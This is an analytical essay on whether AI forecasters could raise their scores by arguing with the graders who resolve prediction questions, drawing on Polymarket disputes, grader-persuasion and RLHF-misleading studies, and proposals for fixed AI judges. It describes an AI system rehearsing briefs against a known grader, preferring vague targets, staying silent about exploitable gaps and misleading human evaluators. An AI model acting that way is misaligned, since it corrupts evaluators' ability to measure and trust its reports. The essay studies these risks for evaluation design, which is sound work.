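Two disputes in June 2026 were partly about dates. In one, traders had bet on whether the bitcoin-holding company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May but disclosed the sale on 1 June. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* reports that about 98.6% of the voting power supported No. In the other, more than $120 million in bets depended on whether a US–Iran memorandum of 15 June was a "permanent peace deal", according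 to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). The verdict was Yes, although one losing trader told CTech that nobody had published a signed document by the deadline and that the talks concerned a 60-day extension. In both cases, a forecaster who was well informed about the event could still have lost badly by misjudging what would count as it happening.

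### What winning the argument is worth

The Brier score shows how much an AI forecaster could gain from such a dispute. Suppose it gave a probability *p* to Yes. Its score is *p*² if the resolver records No and (1 − *p*)² if the resolver records Yes. Turning a No into a Yes therefore lowers its score by

*p*² − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p* − 1

At *p* = 0.9, turning a No into a Yes lowers the score from 0.81 to 0.01, a gain of 0.8. The gain is 0.2 at *p* = 0.6 and zero at *p* = 0.5. Below 0.5, the forecaster gains 1 − 2*p* by turning a Yes into a No. Confident forecasters therefore have the strongest reason to argue when the verdict goes against them. The gain is the same whether or not the original verdict was correct, so the score gives a system no reason to limit itself to good objections.

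A small number of such wins could change a ranking. On FutureSearch's questions, GPT-5's average score was 0.015 worse than Gemini 3 Pro's. If GPT-5 had put 0.9 on the wrong answer to a question and then argued successfully for the opposite verdict, its score on that question would have improved by 0.8. About 28 such reversals across the 1,499 questions, or 1.9%, would have closed the gap. Neither model had any opportunity to do this. The calculation assumes that the new verdicts change only GPT-5's score. If the evaluators rescored both models, and Gemini 3 Pro had also put 0.9 on those answers, both would improve equally and the gap would remain.

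A forecaster can gain almost as much from an annulment. Removing a question with a score of 0.81 from GPT-5's average of 0.149 helps as much as lowering that question's score by 0.66, whereas a complete reversal lowers it by 0.80. An annulment may also take a weaker argument, because the forecaster need only show that the criteria don't settle the question, not that they favour its answer. Traders in the suit dispute did something similar when they argued for a 50-50 verdict or debated a refund for everyone.

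A system that expects to argue about what the outcome counts as has a reason to change its forecast. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) notes that the Brier score rewards honest forecasts, and that is still true here. But if the system can influence how the outcome is recorded, its honest forecast is its estimate of what the record will be after it has done so.

Suppose the criteria, rightly read, will require a Yes with probability *q*. When they require a No, the system argues for a Yes and succeeds with probability *s*. The chance of a recorded Yes, and so the best forecast, is

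*q* + (1 − *q*)*s*

If *q* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.2, the best forecast is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The table shows the effect of better advocacy on a question to which the system gives even odds. Lower scores are better in the last two columns.

| Chance that advocacy succeeds (*s*) | Best forecast | Expected score on the recorded outcome | Expected score on the outcome the criteria require |
|---|---|---|---|
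| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.240 | 0.260 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.188 | 0.313 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.410 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.000 | 0.500 |

The system knows no more about the event in the last row than in the first. Its recorded score improves from that of a coin toss to perfect, while its forecasts become a worse guide to the outcome that the criteria require. It accurately predicts the verdicts, which it partly brought about, but anyone who saw only the recorded scores would conclude that it had become an excellent forecaster.

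Even modest persuasive ability could improve a score about as much as research does. At *s* = 0.2, the expected gain on a coin-toss question is 0.010. Gemini 3 Pro improved by 0.009 on FutureSearch's questions when it had additional research and forecasts on smaller questions. The comparison is loose because few questions are both evenly balanced and open to argument.

The calculation treats *s* as fixed, but in practice it would vary greatly between questions. It should be close to zero for whether Trump said "Ukraine" twenty times when he said it eight times, and higher for whether a jacket is part of a suit. A system that could choose its questions, or set the targets for its own plan, would therefore have a reason to prefer vague ones. If a hospital let the system promise to "substantially improve access to care," the system would have more room to argue about the result a year later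 than if the hospital had insisted on a target for the average wait in days.

### Contested does not mean winnable

All these gains depend on *s* being greater than zero, and a large number of disputes doesn't show that it is. In the suit case, the Yes side ran a large public campaign. Accrue's copy of the market page shows 21,387 comments, and Hamilton's evidence pack circulated widely. Yet support for Yes fell from 7.26% in the first vote to 6.00% in the second and 5.44% in the third. Polymarket's clarification and the penalty for voting with the minority may have kept support low, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the arguments. But they show that a party can have millions of dollars at stake, a defensible reading and a large campaign, and still lose by a wide margin.

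The No side also argued its case, and it won. It is hard to say whether its arguments changed the result, because most of the voting power had opposed Yes from the start. There is no agreed correct verdict to check the result against.

Disputes are also rare. A Polymarket spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that only 0.2% of the site's contracts lead to a UMA vote. If a forecaster had given 0.9 to the losing side in every dispute, reversing all those results would improve its average score by 0.0016, about a tenth of the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. But human traders have limited time to contest their losses, while an AI system could prepare an objection to every unfavourable verdict with little effort. Other question sets may also leave more room for argument. FutureSearch's three resolver agents failed to agree on 8.7% of its questions, even though nobody was trying to influence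 them.

There appears to be no documented case of an AI forecaster improving its score by arguing over a verdict. In most of the experiments described so far, the resolver never saw the forecaster's reasoning, so the lack of cases is weak evidence of what a system would do if it could reply. The system that wrote the hospital plan would have that chance, even without an appeal process, as soon as someone asked it to report on how the plan had gone.

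## Whether argument alone moves a grader off the right verdict

The gains from arguing described in the last section all depend on *s*, the chance that advocacy wins a verdict the criteria do not support. On the first view, argument can change little once the result is known, while on the second it can still change what the grader counts that result as. Nobody seems to have measured *s* for a forecasting question, but several experiments come close by keeping the facts fixed and changing only the persuasion.

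### Appeals added to wrong answers

Mathematics leaves less room for interpretation than almost any other subject, so if persuasion can sway a grader there, it might do so in any subject. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) took problems from six mathematics benchmarks, from elementary arithmetic to college level, and had GPT-4o write solutions containing deliberate errors. Fourteen language models then marked each solution from 0 to 5, first without and then with a persuasive sentence. These sentences had no bearing on the mathematics, so a fair grader would give the same mark, or a lower one for the attempt to influence it.

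The table shows results for the seven strategies on the four graders that the paper covers in most detail. Each strategy has 24 results, one for each grader on each of the six benchmarks.

| Strategy | What the added sentence does | Scores that rose, of 24 | Average rise where the score rose | Average change over all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Claims the grader has approved similar work before | 22 | 3.55% | +3.2% |
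| Authority | Claims an expert has checked the solution | 18 | 2.49% | +1.5% |
| Reciprocity | Asks for fair treatment in return for effort | 23 | 2.34% | +2.2% |
| Identity | Tells the grader that a logical model would agree | 20 | 2.33% | +1.8% |
| Majority | Claims that about 93% of people agree | 11 | 1.41% | −0.7% |
| Flattery | Praises the grader's expertise | 16 | 1.21% | +0.4% |
| Pity | Pleads difficult circumstances | 7 | 0.89% | −1.0% |

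Hwang and colleagues average only the cases in which the score rose. The last column also includes the cases in which it fell, which makes the effect look much smaller. Across all 168 results, the score rose by about 1% on average, or less than 0.04 of a point on the five-point scale.

The appeals raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's marks by 2.4% on average but lowered GPT-4o's by 0.7%. GPT-4o gave a higher mark in only 14 of its 42 results, and the claim of majority support lowered its marks on all six benchmarks. Appeals to consistency and reciprocity still raised its marks slightly. A very small Llama model showed the largest rise of any grader. Its average mark on one set of 40 problems went from 3.07 to 4.69 after it read that an expert had approved the work.

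The appeal to consistency was the strongest, and it also most resembles a real argument over resolution. In the suit dispute, the No side relied on an earlier verdict about the same outfit. That verdict existed, whereas Hwang and colleagues made up the grader's past approval. A resolver could check such a claim if it kept a record of its rulings, but a model that starts each question afresh has no record to check.

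Hwang and colleagues ran three further tests on one grader, Qwen 2.5 14B. In the first, they combined two strategies at a time. Consistency alone raised this grader's marks by an average of 2.4% and identity alone by 1.5%, but the two together raised them by 7.8%. This was the largest increase among the 21 possible pairs, so it shows what an advocate could gain by trying them all and keeping the most effective one.

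In the second test, the grader compared two solutions to each of 100 problems and could declare a tie. Solution A won 36% of the time and solution B won 41%. When the researchers added the consistency appeal to A, A's share rose to 42% and B's barely changed, at 40.5%. Nearly all of A's extra wins came from ties, which fell from 23% to 17.5%. The appeal therefore had the most effect where the grader had no clear preference, and a resolver with vague criteria will often be in that position.

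In the third test, the researchers warned the grader to ignore persuasion and mark only the quality of the solution. The warning weakened the appeals to consistency and pity but not those to identity or reciprocity. Asking the grader to reason before giving a mark tended to make persuasion more effective, because the grader repeated the persuasive language in its reasoning. However, they tried the warning on only one benchmark, where no appeal had raised this grader's marks by more than 1.8%, so there was little inflation to remove.

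All 14 graders date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on 2026 models. The evidence is also mixed on whether stronger models resist persuasion better. Hwang and colleagues found that model size made little difference, but *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) cites work by Zhao and colleagues in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade.

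A 1% change in a mark would seldom turn a No into a Yes. But a stock sentence about effort or expertise is weak advocacy because it isn't about the problem. An advocate in a dispute over criteria would write about the rules and the evidence.

### Resolvers that read each other's reasoning

Models do give such reasons in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*. GPT-5 Nano (called GPT-4o in the results tables), DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B resolved 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market. For each question, all three received the same sources, up to a maximum of ten.

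Working alone, the three models answered between 81.2% and 82.4% of the questions correctly. A majority vote among them scored 82.93%, and a vote weighted by their stated confidence scored 83.43%. When each model could revise its answer after reading the other two models' anonymized answers and reasoning, accuracy fell to 76.11%.

Confident but mistaken models did persuade some correct ones to change their answers, but too rarely to explain the fall in accuracy that the study attributes to this. Only 88 of 3,567 individual answers changed after the models read each other's reasoning. Of these, 45 went from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of two. The group, however, got about 81 fewer questions right than the majority vote had.

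Most of the fall in accuracy must therefore have come before the discussion. The three models' individual accuracy averaged 75.8% after the discussion. Undoing the changes they made during it raises that to only 75.9%, about six points below their average when they worked alone. Something other than the discussion probably made the first answers worse in the second arrangement. One possible cause is that the study used different prompts for it.

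When a model changed its answer, the change was about as likely to be a mistake as a correction, so good arguments had almost no advantage over bad ones. The total of 88 revisions understates the models' influence on each other, because models that already agree have little reason to change. The models initially disagreed on only 187 questions, and the revisions affected 83 questions. If all 83 were among those 187, discussion changed at least one answer on 44% of the disputed questions.

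An advocate could have corrected some of the errors. One question asked whether "Star" would appear on a Taylor Swift album, and its criteria explained how to match words in the lyrics. One model took "Star" to be a performer. The other two looked for the word and missed it, so all three answered No, although the correct verdict was Yes. A forecaster who had predicted Yes could have persuaded the grader to change to the right verdict by pointing to the rule and quoting the lyric.

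This was also a cooperative discussion, which makes it a poor guide to debate. Every model was asked for the right answer, and none gained by defending its own. Each model both argued and graded. In a debate, evaluators assign two systems to opposite answers and reward whichever convinces a separate judge. A debater has a reason to attack weak arguments that a cooperative model might let pass, but also a reason to keep defending an answer it would otherwise give up. A forecaster arguing for its own score also has a reason to keep defending its answer, but nobody has a reason to attack its weak arguments unless evaluators appoint an opponent.

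### People as graders

People can be in a worse position to judge than these models, because they often lack the time to check what they read. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this early on. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model on a reward that approximates people's ratings. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Human evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct.

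In a study by Wen and colleagues, training raised evaluators' approval by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points, depending on the reward, but hardly improved the model's accuracy. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators' acceptance of its answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% under one of the rewards. Their error rate over all questions under that reward reached 58.5%, worse than tossing a coin. In a programming task, approval of faulty programs rose by 18.3 points.

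The model had learned to select convenient evidence, and sometimes to invent it, because answers that looked right earned more reward. Nobody had told it to mislead anyone. The system that reports on its own hospital plan is in a similar position, since its grader has the records but may not have time to read them. The person who settles a forecasting question has an easier task. The criteria are usually short, and the careful human checks of FutureSearch's questions took 13 minutes each, rather than three.

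The passage stayed the same in this experiment, but the model could change everything it wrote about the passage. Later work separated style from substance more strictly. Hwang and colleagues did this for machine graders by leaving the flawed solution unchanged. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) did something similar for people in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*.

Researchers built 68 AI-written debates from four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, using facts from the same story. For most of the debates, they rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a particular bias, by placing information to anchor the judge's view, making the speeches longer, adding logical fallacies or using professional-sounding jargon. Half of these rewrites were meant to help the side that was right.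 Each of 369 people then judged one debate without having read the story, and earned a bonus for naming the real culprit.

The rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but there were too few judges to establish an effect for any single technique.

This figure is higher than it would be for a typical piece of rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and moved none away. They replaced the others until they passed. A system trying to win could do the same filtering, though. The longer speeches also included an extra supporting reason, so they differed in content as well as style. The opponent's speeches stayed the same and never answered the new version,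 so the experiment is closer to one-sided advocacy than its debate format suggests.

The result suggests roughly how much rhetoric might improve a forecaster's score. If GPT-5 could have reversed a random 8.6% of the verdicts that went against it on FutureSearch's questions, its average Brier score of 0.149 would have improved by at most 0.013, because a reversal can remove no more than that question's contribution to the score. That is slightly less than the 0.015 gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The true gain would probably be smaller, because a detective story, unlike most forecasting questions, is written to support more than one answer. An advocate that could pick out the vaguest questions, or offer new readings of the criteria, might do better.

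The most thorough evidence on AI persuasion concerns political opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the changes in rating with those after a chat about a neutral topic.

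Randomly recruited members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research, moved opinions by 8.3 points. AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI system raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers.

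The advantage seems to come mainly from volume. AI systems wrote messages averaging 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the systems did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People's suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false.

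These results measure average agreement, not verdicts, so a 13-point change can't be converted into a share of overturned rulings. The participants had no rule to apply and no right answer to find, and nobody paid them for accuracy. A resolver also has more chance to look up a claim before relying on it than someone in a 14-minute conversation.

The findings about volume probably do apply here, because checking takes time. The unsigned brief in the suit dispute listed about fifty sources, some of which did not support its case. An AI advocate could produce a brief like that for every question it lost. Limiting the length of submissions would be a simple precaution, although AI systems held to human length and speed were still about as persuasive as the coached debaters.

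The effects on opinion also faded, with the AI systems' effect dropping from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later. This does little to protect a score, because the grader only has to be convinced when it records the verdict.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments has an AI system argue to a resolver about a real event under written criteria. Such a test would be fairly simple to run. Researchers would take questions that careful human checkers had already settled, give a resolver the criteria and the evidence, and record its verdict. They would then repeat the process with the same questions, adding only a case written by an AI advocate for a randomly chosen side.

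The share of correct verdicts that the advocate overturns when arguing for the wrong side estimates *s*. The share of mistakes it corrects when arguing for the right side shows what evaluators lose by keeping the forecaster away from the resolver. Evaluators need both figures because a resolver that ignored every submission would have an *s* of zero but would still misread the question about the Taylor Swift album.

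Some verdicts would change without any advocate. FutureSearch's two resolver agents with identical prompts disagreed on 4.7% of the questions. The researchers would therefore need to run the resolver twice without an advocate and count only the additional changes in the advocate's favour. A neutral text of the same length would help separate the effect of the argument from the effect of having more to read.

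The results for clear and vague questions should not be averaged together. If *s* were 0.4 on one question in twenty and zero on the rest, the average would be only 0.02, which would hide the problem.

On the vaguest questions, human checkers might not agree on a right verdict either, so there would be no errors to count. To get round this, Suttle and Lillis collected 15 court cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which appeal judges had disagreed. They had AI advocates of varying quality write arguments for each side, then measured how much the decisions of AI judges depended on which advocate had written the argument. A judge ought to be open to argument, so a change of mind in such a case isn't necessarily a fault, but the verdict shouldn't depend on who is arguing.

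A forecasting version of this test could use the suit dispute, keeping the photographs, news reports and criteria the same but replacing a weaker advocate on the Yes side with a stronger one. If the stronger advocate changed the verdict to Yes, the score would partly measure skill in advocacy. The test might still understate the risk if the advocates were only told to argue, because a system trained on the verdicts could learn what persuades that particular resolver, as the model trained by Wen and colleagues learned what its evaluators would accept.

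## The view that criteria fixed in advance close the opening

Advocates need an open question to argue about, so supporters of fixed criteria would settle the definitions before the event, when nobody knows which reading will favour them. In the suit market, a rule about neckties written on 22 May 2025 would have helped no identifiable trader, but by the end of June, after Zelenskyy had appeared without a tie, every trader could work out how much they would gain or lose from such a rule.

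The criteria need to be fixed before the first forecast as well as before the event. A forecaster that has already put 0.9 on Yes gains from any change that lets more outcomes count as Yes, even if the event is months away. Before it makes a forecast, it can adapt to either version of the criteria. Suppose there was a 0.6 chance that Zelenskyy would wear a matching jacket and trousers, and a 0.1 chance that he would wear them with a tie. The best forecast is 0.6 if the criteria do not require a tie and 0.1 if they do.

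The forecaster would still prefer the definition with the tie requirement, because its expected Brier score with honest forecasts is 0.09 under that definition and 0.24 under the other. Writing the definition early removes the reason to bend it towards a known result, but a system that writes its own criteria can still set itself an easy test. The hospital should therefore choose the waiting-time target itself.

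### What to settle before the forecast

Metaculus's guide to writing questions, which Gil quotes, tells writers not to worry about being pedantic when they define terms. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" The robotaxi company could be said to expand when it issues a press release, gets a testing permit or carries a paying passenger, and these events could be months apart.

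Names need the same care. *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?*, a July 2026 article in the newsletter Free Systems, describes an English case about a sale of cotton due to arrive from Bombay on a ship called the *Peerless*. Two ships of that name were sailing that season, one in October and one in December, and the buyer and seller each meant a different one. The court held that they had never reached an agreement. A departure date would have identified the ship, just as a sentence about the Lebanese government would have settled the argument over the ceasefire with Hezbollah.

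The criteria should say which sources count and which takes priority if they conflict. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, describes a market on Venezuela's presidential election in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* (January 2026). The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, but the opposition and international observers alleged fraud, so official information and credible reporting pointed to different verdicts. Relying on a single source avoids such conflicts, but a cheat then has to tamper with only one source. Hall also mentions a contract on territory in Ukraine that depended on an online map, which someone allegedly edited.

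A question needs one deadline for the event and another for the evidence. Strategy sold bitcoin before its market's deadline but disclosed the sale a day after the deadline, which led to a dispute. A rule counting any sale made by 31 May and disclosed by the company by 30 June would have prevented it.

The source used to resolve a question can become unavailable if a website closes or an agency stops collecting data, so the Metaculus guide recommends naming a fallback source in advance. The contract on North Korea's missile did not have one.

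The drafter should imagine borderline cases and decide in advance whether each one counts. For example, FutureSearch's sample question about a federal law on self-driving vehicles excludes executive orders, agency rules and state laws. Other people can help find gaps, and Gil notes that Polymarket has offered bounties of hundreds of dollars for flaws in its criteria.

The criteria should specify how a question resolves if the evidence leaves doubt. Annulling doubtful questions gives every forecaster heading for a bad result a reason to create doubt, while a default of No gives that reason only to those who leaned towards No. The default also changes what an honest forecaster should say. If an event has a 0.6 chance of happening, and the evidence will be unclear in a tenth of the cases where it happens, a default of No lowers the best forecast from 0.6 to 0.54, the chance that the question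 resolves Yes.

### The suit question, rewritten

Here is how the suit contract might have looked with these points settled on the day it opened.

| Point to settle | Original contract | Rewritten contract |
|---|---|---|
| Term | "Wearing a suit", with no definition | A jacket and full-length trousers of the same colour, worn with a necktie |
| Sources | "A consensus of credible reporting" | Photographs or video from Reuters, the Associated Press or Agence France-Presse; captions and headlines do not count |
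| Deadlines | Images taken and released between 22 May and 30 June | Worn between 22 May and 30 June, Kyiv time; images published by 7 July |
| Fallback | None | Official images from the Ukrainian presidency, if the agencies have no full-length picture |
| Boundary cases | No rule on styles of clothing | A bow tie counts; a military dress uniform does not, even with a tie |
| Default | No, if the conditions are not met | No, unless a single image clearly shows every required item |

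Under the new wording, Zelenskyy's outfit at the NATO summit counts as a No because he wore no tie. Without the tie requirement, the same pictures would most likely produce a Yes. Either version would have left traders with much less to argue about than the original. The tie is a convenient test because it is visible in photographs, whereas checking the dictionary's requirement of matching cloth might take a closer look at the fabric.

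This exercise is easier in hindsight. But Zelenskyy's clothes had already been in the news for months, so a careful drafter could have foreseen a dark jacket without a tie.

The rewrite may also measure the wrong thing. A necktie is poor evidence for anyone who saw the market as a bet on peace. Gil describes this as a trade-off between ambiguity and misalignment. Misalignment here means a gap between what the criteria measure and what the asker wants to know. One partial remedy in his article is to ask several precise questions about related events. In this case, one could be whether the two sides sign a ceasefire by a given date.

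Even the new contract leaves room for a dispute. Suppose Zelenskyy had worn a tie with a black jacket and very dark blue trousers. The jacket and trousers might look the same colour in one agency's photograph and different in another's. The drafter could add a rule about colour, and then perhaps one about lighting, but the rules would always leave some case uncovered.

Hall describes a market that led to a dispute even though its contract named an exact source. Traders bet on when the US government shutdown of 2025 would end, as reported on the website of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the agency did not update its site until the 13th, so traders who had correctly predicted the 12th lost. They could argue that the question was about the shutdown itself, and the winners could reply that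 the rules relied on the website. Both sides could agree on what had happened and what the rule said, but still disagree about whether to follow the rule when it gave the wrong date.

### Fixing the grader too

Hall would fix the grader at the same time as the criteria. Whoever creates a contract would also choose a dated version of a language model, the exact prompt it will receive and the information sources it may use, and would record these choices on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. Traders could inspect them before betting. After the event, the model would run with that prompt, and its answer would decide who gets paid. Hall calls this model a judge, although it uses news sources and gets no input from the traders.

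Fixing the rules and the grader in advance is attractive because nobody can change either after learning the result. The grading model also owns no shares in the market, unlike some of the token holders who vote on Polymarket disputes. Hall accepts that the model will make mistakes, but argues that it "doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable", because traders can allow for its tendencies. Predictability is a reasonable standard for a bet, but it is less satisfactory for evaluating a forecaster, which could raise its score by studying the grader instead of the events it is meant to predict.

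Accuracy also depends heavily on the subject. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, a confidence-weighted vote of three models was right on 92.9% of sports questions, 79.4% of politics questions and 58.0% of questions about companies. In 67 of the 486 markets that contained more than one question, the vote was right on some questions and wrong on others, although the models had the same evidence for every question in a market. Traders who know the model and the prompt may therefore struggle to predict the verdict.

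Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* (2026) objects to Hall's plan because the losing side may get a different answer if it runs the same model with the same prompt. Graphics processors perform many calculations at once, and the order in which they finish can vary, causing tiny numerical differences that can grow into different text. The company EigenAI claims to have solved the problem with identical processors and custom software that enforces a strict order. It reports identical outputs across 10,000 test runs, with little loss of speed.

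Even if the claim holds up, exact calculation solves only part of the problem. A model that searches the web tomorrow may find different pages, so the evaluator also has to save the evidence, as the multi-agent study did. The model must also remain available. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Hoffman propose "Choice of Model" clauses for commercial contracts, which would name a model, a version and a procedure for filling gaps. They suggest that a clause naming no version should apply to the model's successors, so parties who want the original would have to say so. A model that anyone can download and keep would be safer for a hospital plan that takes a year to assess.

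Reproducing a verdict doesn't make it right. If small variations would lead a model to answer Yes 60% of the time, making the calculation deterministic selects one answer and repeats it. Taking the majority of three independent runs would give a Yes 65% of the time, so the question would still be close.

Anyone who will later be allowed to address a known grader can practice persuading it first. Suppose a misleading brief has a 2% chance of persuading the grader. If a system tests 100 different briefs in private, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Similar briefs would tend to fail together, so the true figure would be lower. But exact reproducibility, which lets the public check a verdict, also makes rehearsal more useful, because a brief that succeeds in private will succeed again if the rest of the input stays the same.

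Hall's design answers this well because the parties can't submit a brief. To cheat, someone would have to plant a story in one of the model's sources, which Hall thinks would be expensive at a major news outlet and perhaps feasible at a smaller one. That doesn't help when the grader has to read the system's own account, such as a report on its hospital plan.

The evaluator could also test the criteria before the evaluation begins. Arbel and Hoffman expect parties to run a draft contract through the chosen model before signing, to see how it would fill each gap. An evaluator could similarly invent twenty possible outcomes, ask the grading model for a verdict on each, and rewrite the criteria wherever the verdicts were wrong or unstable. The evaluator shouldn't rely on the system under test to report the gaps. Arbel and Hoffman point out that a party who dislikes the model's reading might stay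 silent to get the deal signed, and a system that had found a gap it could exploit would have a similar reason not to report it.

Hiding the grader's identity until the verdict would make rehearsal harder, but it would remove the transparency that Hall wants. It might also do little to prevent rehearsal, because models share weaknesses. In the multi-agent study, when DeepSeek V3 got a question wrong, Llama 3.3 70B was also wrong 77.0% of the time. An advocate could practise on a similar model and hope the same argument worked on the hidden one.

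Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* proposes a human check on the fixed model. Gensyn, a company developing a system of this kind, would let token holders overturn the model's verdict, but only with a large majority. Let *ε* be the chance that the verdict is wrong and *α* the share of votes needed to overturn it. A cheat needs a share *α* to overturn a correct verdict, but only 1 − *α* to stop everyone else from correcting a wrong one. Gensyn defines the system's vulnerability as the larger of

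(1 − *ε*)(1 − *α*) and *εα*

Each expression multiplies the chance of a situation by the share of the vote that the cheat doesn't need. The two are equal when *α* = 1 − *ε*, which makes the vulnerability *ε*(1 − *ε*). For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, the best threshold is 95% and the vulnerability is 0.0475. If cheats can choose the first verdict, the lowest vulnerability that any threshold can guarantee is 0.5.

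This result holds only if nobody with a stake can influence *ε*. Suppose the model also reads briefs, and a rehearsed argument turns a fifth of its correct verdicts into wrong ones. The error rate rises from 0.05 to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24. With the threshold still at 95%, the vulnerability becomes 0.24 × 0.95 = 0.228, almost five times as high. The high threshold now protects the advocate's victory, since 5% of the votes is enough to block a correction. Gensyn recommends auditing a model's errors on old questions before using it. That audit would have to include hostile briefs to measure this risk.

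### What Polymarket's disputes show about drafting

If clear wording prevents disputes, a reader should be able to guess from the rules which markets will be disputed. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) tested this on Polymarket in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* They downloaded its records on 27 October 2025 and found 140,582 events. Users had disputed 558 of these, or about 0.4%, which had attracted $972 million in trading. Of the disputed events, 31.5% were about sports, 20.4% about politics and 16.7% about cryptocurrency.

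In the prediction test, four models saw a dozen worked examples and then the rules and dates of 1,098 other events. Half of these had led to a dispute, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In a separate test, five models with web access had to settle 259 disputed markets that had reached a final resolution, using only information from before the final decision. Each model answered three times per market, and the researchers compared its majority answer with the official result. In the table below, the figures for undisputed events are calculated from the precision and recall that Wen, Zhou and Huang report.

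| Model | Accuracy at predicting disputes | Disputed events flagged | Undisputed events flagged | Match with final resolution | Same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.0% | 34% | 20% | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 54.1% | 34% | 26% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 47.3% | 32% | 37% | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 26% | 46% | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | not tested | not tested | not tested | 71.4% | 86.1% |

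DeepSeek had the highest match rate, agreeing with the official result in 232 of the 259 markets (89.58%), but matching the official result doesn't make an answer correct. Gensyn describes a market on whether Ukraine would sign a minerals deal with the United States before April 2025. Gensyn says a holder of more than 25% of the voting tokens forced a Yes with no evidence that a deal existed. This test would mark a model wrong for correctly answering No to such a question.

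Suppose the official results were correct in 90% of the markets. If DeepSeek disagreed only with correct results, its accuracy would be about 80%. If its disagreements included all the mistaken results, its accuracy would be nearly 100%. The agreement rate would be the same in both cases, so it can't establish DeepSeek's accuracy on its own. The rate is also hard to judge because Wen, Zhou and Huang do not report how many of the markets resolved No. If 80% did, always answering No would have matched 80% of the results. The models might also have agreed with some results because they read public arguments about the dispute or had seen the outcome in training.

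The last column shows that Qwen Max gave the same answer three times in 96.1% of the markets, while GPT-4o did so in only 64.1%. This matters for Hall's proposal because the choice of model can greatly affect whether a verdict is repeatable, even before anyone controls the order of the calculations. Some of the variation may come from the web searches rather than the models' reasoning.

Wen, Zhou and Huang conclude that disputes come mainly from conflicting reports, changing facts and late confirmation, and that the wording of the rules is not decisive. The results on predicting disputes give this some support, since even Claude missed two-thirds of the disputed events.

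But something in the text, either the rules or the dates, was related to disputes, even though GPT-4o drew the wrong conclusion from it. With 1,098 events, random guessing would usually score within three points of 50%, so GPT-4o's 40% is too low to be chance. It flagged undisputed events much more often than disputed ones, and reversing all its answers would have produced an accuracy of 60%, higher than any of the models achieved.

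Free Systems found a stronger signal by a different method. Its researchers collected 10,000 sets of rules from Kalshi and Polymarket and had GPT-4.1 grade a large sample of them on ten possible flaws. They then trained a statistical model on the grades and the record of disputes. Given one disputed and one undisputed contract, the model picked the disputed one about three times in four. Claude's flags in the other study would score 57% on the same measure, with ties broken at random. The most useful warning signs were a vague central question, uncertainty about which person or organisation counted, and no named source. Contracts with the worst overall grade were 3.4 times as likely to end in a dispute as those with the best.

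The two studies used different samples, and Free Systems left out disputes that arose only because someone had proposed a result too early, which are hard to predict from a contract's wording. Its researchers worry that some famous disputes may have been in GPT-4.1's training data and influenced how it graded the rules, so they plan to repeat the test on contracts that have not yet resolved.

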